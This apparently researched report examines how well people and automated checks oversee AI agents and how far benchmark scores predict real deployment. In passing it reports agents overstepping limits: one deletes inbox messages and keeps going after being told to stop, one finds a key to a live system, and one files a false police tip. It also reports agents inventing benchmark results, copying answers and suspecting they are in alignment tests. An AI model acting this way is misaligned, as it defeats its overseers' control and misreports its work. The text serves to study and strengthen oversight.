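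These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, including every session with serious harm. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates. Users may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

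### What independent studies found

Researchers outside the AI companies have run smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Half the requests were unsafe. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

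*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people program with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the supplied checks. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a note hidden in a job applicant's CV skewed the agent's advice on whom to hire.

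| Study | What people had to notice | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | An unsafe request | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | An unsafe request | 75.8% |
| Yan, approving every action | An action beyond the task | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in code | 39.4% |
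| Li and colleagues | Deception by a compromised agent | 8.6% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the results support Anthropic's general finding that people miss a lot. Bad requests were most common in the two studies with the highest rates, making up half of all requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven in 18 in Yan's. People will probably do worse in ordinary work, where a dangerous action may turn up once in thousands of prompts. Some approvals in Yan's study were also not really mistakes. When participants approved every action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people might welcome it.

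People approve far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives more information. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. That fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when the prompt connected those facts in a statement of what the action would do. The last drop is small enough to be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequences shown and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, which would add nearly an hour a day for someone who reviews 200 actions daily. Prompts for coding agents often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of those 105, the prompt showed a command without making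 clear what it would do to the user's files.

Yan also tested a second group, who were asked to review only the actions that an automated check found suspicious. The check flagged all seven actions beyond the task, along with three legitimate ones, and allowed the rest. Participants saw ten prompts instead of 18, but they still approved 46% of the actions beyond the task, slightly more than the group asked about every action. The prompts described each action neutrally, with no hint that the check had found anything wrong, so a prompt that explained the concern might have worked better.

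A third group in the same study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the actions that reached them and went beyond the task. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

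People are also poor judges of their own vigilance. When participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a hidden fault, 79% of the time they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Those who found the fault spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a successful task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault.

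### Why oversight weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People easily fall into it when an agent writes fluently and has usually been right. Approval fatigue occurs when people face one prompt after another and stop paying attention to what they approve. An agent can also produce work faster than anybody could read it, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". This overload can go unnoticed for a long time because the approvals continue until something fails.

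Two further causes take longer to develop. As a system does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is less prepared to take over when the system fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument and applies it to agents.

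Suppose a travel clerk used to change 40 flights a day and knew from experience which fares allowed it. Now an agent makes the changes and the clerk approves them. In the first week, the clerk may lose track of individual bookings, because reading "change approved" gives a weaker grasp of a trip than arranging it. This is a loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what it implies. After a year, the clerk's skill has also faded. The clerk still has to handle the bookings the agent could not, and these are harder than the ones the clerk used to practise on.

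Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its model on them, the model learns from a tired reviewer's careless approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make careful review less likely.

Their case is stronger for some causes than for others. Controlled studies have repeatedly shown automation bias, and Anthropic's experiment is consistent with fatigue over a single session. The evidence that people who use AI agents lose skill is thinner. It includes programmers' own accounts and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding does not show that they could no longer supervise one.

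In code reviews, it is hard to tell carelessness from justified trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests habit rather than well-founded trust. But better code would also need fewer comments, and all four of the main agents were updated that year. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot establish which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the growth of automatic approval among experienced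 Claude Code users.

### Can better working conditions restore oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Some slow the reviewer down at important moments, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's. Others save the reviewer's attention for work that needs it. An agent can finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, and ordinary software can check anything that requires no judgement before the reviewer sees it. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They can also choose reviewers who know the work and do not gain from approving it.

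One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. The rule for when a check is worth doing depends on d, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Most organisations lack this number, so managers usually have to guess it. If a travel agency planted 20 wrong bookings and its clerk caught six, it would estimate d at 30%. An estimate from so few errors is rough, but it is better than assuming that the clerk reads everything. The agency would have to remove the planted bookings before they reached an airline.

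Each remedy has a drawback. Rotation and practice without AI use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Measuring how long reviewers take is workplace surveillance, and a reviewer whose manager watches that number may learn to wait before clicking. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Mitchell and colleagues drew their list largely from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested it as a whole on people who supervise agents.

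They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their detection of hidden faults rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although their confidence was no better calibrated. People can apparently improve when someone shows them what they missed, but this rarely happens when an unnoticed error does no visible harm.

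Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the second objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports them, since better prompts more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved. But people still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests with the best prompt, and no display can give a reviewer more time or expertise. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and the user could easily check the problem.

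The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained models to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training on people's preferences is not enough if those people approve whatever sounds confident. Their reply is convincing for today's agents, but it shows only that something must catch the errors, and in many cases that could be software rather than a person.

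### Automated review of actions

In automated review, a second model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and allows or blocks it. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user must approve actions again. Anthropic made this the starting mode for most subscribers in August 2026 and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later extended it to every plan.

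The check doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite a colleague's work.

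In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a larger, independent test. They tested the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that other people's files are off limits.

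| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions the check approved | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Authorised actions the check blocked | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked once the request stated the limits | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help, because the missing information was not in the request. Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

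These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, where the planted commands were clearly dangerous. A command that would wipe a disk is easier to recognise than one that deletes the wrong person's files. Yang and colleagues took their statements of the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so those statements were complete, but a user in an unconstrained setting cannot foresee every limit an agent might need.

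Checks also have to deal with prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with automated review switched on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constant permission prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

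An 11% miss rate still matters when agents take many actions. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a check that misses 11% will let about one dangerous action through each month. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its testers' poor performance as long as such reviews are rare. An engineer who reviews one database change a week, with its consequences set out, can give it more attention than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the session.

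### Controls that do not depend on constant attention

Other controls limit the damage a mistake can do, even if neither a person nor a model notices it in time. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) argues that an agent's reliability depends mainly on the system built around the model. Its advice is sound and comes mostly from established software engineering and from reasoning about how agents fail, but Nowaczyk does not measure how many accidents each control prevents.

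#### Narrow permissions

Giving an agent access only to what its task requires limits the harm from a misread instruction, a prompt injection or a misused credential. Nowaczyk recommends giving agents read-only access by default and allowing changes only through specific tools whose effects can be reversed. A booking agent could then read every reservation but change only the one its user named.

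An agent limited by permissions stops whenever a job needs something its owner did not foresee. Someone has to set up and revise the permissions, and people who tire of this may grant the agent every permission. Plain-language rules also have to be matched to the right tools. When Yan had a model sort 120 tools into categories such as spending and deleting, a "never" rule would have failed to block 14% of the tools it should have covered.

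#### Separate test and live systems

An agent working on a copy can delete the wrong file or break a program without affecting customers. A sandbox applies the same idea to a single computer by restricting which files an agent can change and which outside systems it can reach. It can also reduce the number of approval prompts, since actions inside it need less review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code, but notes that the protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. PocketOS had a separate test system, but its agent found a key to the live one.

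Isolation makes an agent less useful for work that depends on the outside world. An agent cannot book a real flight from a simulation, and every new connection to the internet weakens the isolation. A test copy also never matches the live system exactly, so a change that works in the copy may fail in the live system. Moving a change from test to live is a good time for careful human review, because it happens much less often than the steps that led to it.

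#### Backups the agent cannot reach

If an agent deletes data, people can restore it from a backup after an interruption, as long as the agent cannot delete the backup too. The agent's credentials must therefore give it no access to where the backups are stored, even indirectly through a command that deletes a database and its backups together. Keeping older versions protects against errors that nobody notices for weeks, because a recent backup may already contain them.

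This protection costs money for storage and limits how much of the system the agent can manage on its own. A company that backs up once a day can still lose a day's bookings, and restoring a backup cannot reverse a payment or recall an email containing private information.

#### Spending and step limits

Limits on money, time and the number of steps stop an agent that repeats a mistake or gets stuck in a loop. They need to cover the total as well as each action. Suppose a faulty agent tries to buy the same £90 ticket 200 times in a day. A limit of £100 per purchase would allow all 200, at a cost of £18,000, but adding a limit of £500 a day would stop the agent after five.

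A limit does not stop a single harmful action that falls below it, such as sending a confidential file. A limit that is too low interrupts legitimate work, possibly halfway through a booking, after the agent has cancelled the old flight but before it has bought the new one. Nowaczyk concedes that choosing limits is difficult. Past runs can help, but an unusual job may need a higher limit, and someone has to decide when to raise it.

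#### Logs

A log can help people discover a mistake sooner and lets them work out what to repair, but it doesn't prevent mistakes by itself. The scaffold should record each tool call and its result, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Nowaczyk recommends records that nobody can alter and that let engineers replay a run. Storing these records costs money, and they can contain passwords, messages and customers' details that need protection.

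Someone also has to look at the records. Anthropic had a complete record of its model's false police tip for 72 days before anyone found it. Automatic alerts for a few unusual events, such as a deletion, a new payee or access to an unfamiliar system, are more practical than asking a person to read everything. But people will learn to ignore the alerts if too many are false, as they do when they get too many prompts.

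#### A tested way to stop and undo

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A reliable stop has to act from outside the model, by ending the program or cancelling the agent's credentials. This limits long-running failures but is of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds. Stopping abruptly can also leave work half done, so the designer needs to decide in advance what state the system should return to.

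Undoing an action can mean restoring an earlier version, holding a deletion for two days before it takes effect, or making a second transaction that cancels the first. These measures slow the agent or take up storage, and some actions cannot be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners deciding what to let an agent do still care about whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

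An organisation can learn whether its stop and undo procedures work only if it tries them. It can start a harmless job on a test system, cut the agent off halfway, restore the data and time how long that takes. The exercise takes staff time and may interrupt other work, but it can reveal that a backup is incomplete or that the only person who knows how to restore it is away.

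## What does a benchmark score say about real use?

Suppose an airline wants an agent to change bookings for its customers, and a supplier reports that its agent scored 85% on a benchmark. The airline can expect the agent to handle about 85% of its customers' requests correctly only if the benchmark's scoring is right, its tasks represent the airline's work, the test conditions match those of use, and it measures the outcome the airline cares about. Researchers have found problems in all four areas. Some of these problems make scores too high and others make them too low, so the airline can't correct for them by subtracting a few points.

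### Errors in scoring

Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent passes one of τ-bench's airline tasks only if its changes leave the database in the expected state. A program can check this the same way every time, but the score is reliable only if the expected state is correct. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 original tasks as having known issues. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to past dates. Other answer keys required cancellations that the airline's policy did not allow, so an agent that followed the policy failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which examined records of agents' runs, counted 25 faulty tasks. Nine had inconsistent policies, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

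The highest accuracy on Princeton's list for all 50 tasks is 58.8%. On the 26 tasks without known issues, it is 83.1%, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent that solved only those 26 tasks would score 52% on the full set, so the agent with 58.8% must have passed some of the faulty tasks, possibly by breaking the airline's rules or guessing what an ambiguous request meant. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, has since corrected many of the tasks, according to its *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*.

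Careful review does not always prevent such errors. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test for coding agents, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and changes the code, and a program then runs tests the agent has not seen. OpenAI had three experts check each problem before releasing the benchmark in August 2024. But on 23 February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

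One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the bug report, so working code that used any other name failed. The audit covered only hard problems, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems it found, about 82, make up 16% of all 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models may have had little room left to improve legitimately.

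The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes. Models don't have this advantage when they work on a company's private code. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

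OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are weak enough to pass incomplete work. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. In one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

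Such errors can change which agent looks best. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the firm replaced it with another test, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. A company using the index to choose between them could have made a different choice a few weeks later, although neither agent had changed.

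### Do the tasks represent the work?

A correctly scored benchmark can still contain the wrong mix of tasks. In 13 of the 25 τ-bench airline tasks that *Log analysis* considers valid, the simulated customer has instructions to push the agent to break the airline's policy. If an agent handled 95% of ordinary requests correctly, but only 60% of requests from customers who push it to break the rules, it would score about 77% on those 25 tasks. If only one in 20 of an airline's real customers behaved this way, the agent would handle about 93% of their requests correctly. An airline whose customers mostly contact it to dispute its rules would see a rate closer to 60%.

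Benchmark designers also choose tasks for their difficulty. OWE-Bench, a benchmark of long engineering jobs, rejected any task on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated best. About 400 tasks passed its automated checks, but only 26 made it into the benchmark. The best model's score of 54.6% is therefore for tasks that the designers chose partly because agents did poorly on them. Agents would probably score higher on routine engineering.

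The opposite problem arises when a benchmark's tasks are simpler than real work. The human-written fixes in a sample from SWE-bench Verified changed an average of about 17 lines of code, while those in an earlier study by METR changed more than 500. Testing skills separately can also mislead. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, cites a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-4 often satisfied a single requirement, such as the budget, but produced a plan that met all of them only 0.6% of the time. Later systems reached about 65% with the help of software that checked their plans, but scores on single requirements still don't show how often an agent produces a plan that works as a whole, which is what a traveller needs.

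### What happens when conditions change?

An agent may do well on the cases available during testing and worse on new ones. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *OWE-Bench*. Their agents had four to 18 hours for tasks such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft or forecasting a storm surge. The agents could develop their solutions on provided cases, and the researchers then scored the finished work on both these cases and hidden ones. The hidden cases are like those a company meets after it deploys an agent.

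In one task, agents wrote software to turn engineering drawings into 3D models. The best attempt by Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored a perfect 1.00 on each of two example parts, but 0.14 and 0.00 on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare scores on provided and hidden cases, work by 14 models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The agents predicted a drop of only 5.5 points. They also tended to overestimate their scores on the provided cases, so their forecasts of the hidden score were 21 points too high on average. When asked for a range that would contain the hidden score 80% of the time, they gave one that contained it in only 55% of runs.

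The gap depended on how the provided cases differed from the hidden ones.

| Provided and hidden cases | Average gap | How much of the gap agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Both drawn in the same way | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
| Provided cases came with their answers | 20.9 points | About half |
| Hidden cases deliberately different | 23.8 points | About a quarter |

The largest of these averages, for deliberately different cases, depends heavily on two tasks in which a solution had to work on new machines or in new regions of the world. Those tasks had gaps of 67 and 70 points, and without them the average falls to 9.0. On five of the nine tasks whose cases came from the same source, the gap was at most 3.1 points. An airline that tests an agent on last month's bookings may therefore get a good estimate of how the agent will do on next month's, but a poor estimate of how it would do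 at another airline with different fare rules.

In an experiment on two tasks, researchers gave agents another hour and told them to validate every change on the provided cases. These agents scored no better on the hidden cases than agents given a neutral instruction. Their checks covered only the provided cases, so they could not reveal failures that occurred only on other cases. In software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. About half of the runs included a warning that the work might fail on new cases, but the forecasts in those runs were just as overconfident as in the others.

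The time limit can also affect the result. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, it scored 14.3 points higher, even though most of its eight-hour runs finished within four hours. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when both had an eighth of the normal time or less, but Claude Fable 5.2 won by 10 points with the full time. The normal limit for a typical task is eight hours, so a company that needs results within an hour could choose the wrong model from the main leaderboard.

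In customer service, real use may differ from a benchmark by something as simple as a noisy phone line. Sierra found that voice agents did worse than text agents even with clear audio, and that realistic calls widened the gap substantially. If an agent mishears a customer's name or email address, it cannot confirm who is calling, and the rest of the call fails.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world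 behaviour harder to predict, although the finding does not show that the model changed its behaviour.

### Passing tests and producing acceptable work

Automated tests can show whether an agent's code passes them, but a software project needs code that its maintainers, who decide which changes to include, will accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they rarely did.

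Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of tasks on which maintainers would accept a model's work was on average 24 percentage points lower than its benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

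The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as they rejected the human-written ones. If some of the human-written changes no longer met the projects' standards, rejecting them was not a mistake, and the adjustment could overcorrect in the AI's favor. METR also gave each agent only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

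How much the gap matters also depends on why maintainers rejected the work. Some changes were untidy or did not follow the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug. If a company's programmers review every change, they can correct untidy code, though this takes time. Changes that don't work are a greater risk for a company that lets an agent change its live software without review.

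On 27 October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model. This score can't be compared directly with the roughly 80% that older models scored on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks and the standard are both different. The FrontierCode score is more useful to a company that wants code its programmers will accept, but a maintainer can still accept a change that causes trouble months later.

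### Benchmark scores and users' ratings

In most benchmarks, an agent works alone, while many people work with one over several rounds of instructions and corrections. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They randomly assigned a model to each new conversation and asked users to rate the agent out of five stars after each piece of work. The study covered more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, but users rated only 1,747 of the sessions.

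The researchers compared changes in these ratings with changes in scores on seven benchmarks, each matched to a similar kind of work. When they replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, ratings rose for all seven kinds of work, while scores rose on four benchmarks, fell on two and did not change on one. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it lower for four of the seven kinds of work and 7.8% lower overall. Scores and ratings diverged most for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5's benchmark score was 19.0% higher and its user rating was 17.9% lower.

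Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between benchmark changes and rating changes for the first replacement and −0.18 for the second. The second figure appears to be wrong, because their table gives a correlation of about +0.3. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with only seven kinds of work it would have to be above about 0.75. GPT-5's lower overall rating is stronger evidence that a model can improve on benchmarks without pleasing its users more.

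Users' ratings are also an imperfect measure of success. The people who left ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't, and all of them used one product with models from 2025. A satisfied user may have missed a serious error. In the study of hidden faults by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had not noticed a fault in code were usually confident in that code. A company deciding whether to let an agent work alone therefore needs evidence about errors as well as satisfaction.

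### When does a score settle a decision?

A benchmark settles a decision only if the same decision is right in every situation that could have produced the score. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turned this idea into a formal test. Suppose a company is considering a set of agents. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark gives about agent s, and D(s) the right decision about that agent. The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is a rule φ such that

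D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every agent s.

The company could then make the right decision from the benchmark result alone. If two agents have the same result but need different decisions, no rule based only on that result can be right for both.

Suppose an airline will let an agent change bookings unattended only if it is accurate and never exceeds a customer's spending limit. The benchmark measures accuracy but not spending.

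| Agent | Benchmark score | Exceeds spending limits? | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | No | Deploy |
| B | 90% | Yes | Do not deploy |
| C | 70% | No | Do not deploy |
| D | 70% | Yes | Do not deploy |

The airline can reject both agents that scored 70%, because neither is good enough. It cannot decide about A and B from their scores alone, because both scored 90% but the airline should deploy only A. Measuring accuracy more precisely would not help, because A and B are equally accurate. A separate test of spending limits would distinguish them and give the airline enough evidence to decide about all four agents.

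Mansouri and Arai applied the test to data on chemicals, materials and images of handwritten digits, none of which concern AI agents. In Tox21, a collection of chemical tests, they asked whether the results of seven tests settled the result of an eighth. By their measure, the evidence was mixed for 97.9% of the data, because chemicals with identical results on the seven tests could differ on the eighth. For digit images, a program's classification of a clean image did not settle whether it would also cope with distorted copies in 22.7% of cases. In an artificial example where the decision depended heavily on something the benchmark did not measure, even perfect benchmark results settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates.

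The definition is very strict, because one exception makes a whole group of identical results count as mixed. In Tox21, choosing the most common answer for each group was wrong only 1.19% of the time, even though nearly all the evidence was mixed. Many businesses would accept that error rate for a minor, reversible action, but not for one that could destroy a database. Mansouri and Arai recognise this and also propose a version that accounts for how serious mistakes are.

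They then tried making a decision only where the evidence appeared to settle it and taking another measurement in every other case. In Tox21, the error rate fell from 1.19% to 0.027%. In JARVIS, a collection of materials data, it started at 20.3% and fell to 0.128%. Most of the improvement came from measuring directly what the decision depended on, since the original evidence settled fewer than 3% of cases in either collection. In JARVIS, the extra measurements were worthwhile if each cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. In Tox21, where mistakes were already rare, each had to cost less than about 1.2% as much.

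For agents in unconstrained settings, the test can show that a score is insufficient but not that it is sufficient. A score is insufficient if two agents with the same score need different decisions, as may be the case when one fails predictably and the other fails equally often but at random. Showing that a score is sufficient would require ruling out every such pair, including agents that differ only in situations nobody has thought of.

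### What benchmarks can still do

Benchmarks are useful for ruling out weak agents. Tests usually leave out many of the difficulties of real work, so an agent that fails a third of simple, correctly scored bookings is unlikely to do better with real customers. But a low score can be misleading if the tasks are faulty, the scaffold is poor or the time limit is too short, so a company should look at some of the failures before it rejects an agent.

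Benchmarks can also compare agents or versions of the same agent, often more reliably than they predict performance in use. In OWE-Bench, scores on the provided cases were too high, but they put the 14 models in nearly the same order as the hidden cases did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical orders). The clearest exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose score dropped by 35 points on the hidden cases. It ranked eighth, but would have ranked fifth if scored only on the cases it could see.

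A fair comparison also requires the same version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests work on the command line, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later corrected another 19 tasks and removed those that all the latest models solved every time, which tends to lower scores. Someone comparing an agent's scores across these versions could mistake a change in the test for a change in the agent. Albayaydh and colleagues give a similar warning about reported progress in general.

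A benchmark may be most useful to a deployer for exposing specific failures, provided that someone reads the records of the runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used automated analysis to search such records and found that Claude Opus 4.1 booked every flight in business class for a customer who wanted to keep the return flights in economy. Other agents exceeded a customer's budget or booked a flight from the wrong city. The records also showed unearned successes. One agent found the answer to its task in the benchmark's own data online, and another, unable to get a program to run, entered invented results.

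An airline can act on errors like these without knowing how often they will occur in real use. It could add ordinary software that checks the cabin, departure city and price against the customer's request before each payment, then rerun the same tasks to see whether the errors have stopped.

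## How can test results inform a decision to deploy?

Most teams that deployed agents in 2025 relied on people to check the output, and few used formal benchmarks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 deployed systems, collected between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs, and instead tried different versions on live users or asked experts for feedback. Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% had people check the results, though respondents could name several methods. Of 60 agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

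Benchmarks are lacking partly because each company has to build its own, and some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. Feedback can also be slow. If an agent makes a mistake while preparing a request for insurance approval, the first sign may be a financial loss or a delay for the patient. Teams compensated by limiting what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance, and one team's agent investigated software faults but could only write a report for engineers.

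These figures describe a particular group at a particular time. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks, and six of the 20 systems were still pilots. Later surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether the ten-step figure still holds. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. The survey found that 52.4% of organisations tested agents on prepared cases. Among those with agents in live use, 22.8% did no evaluation.

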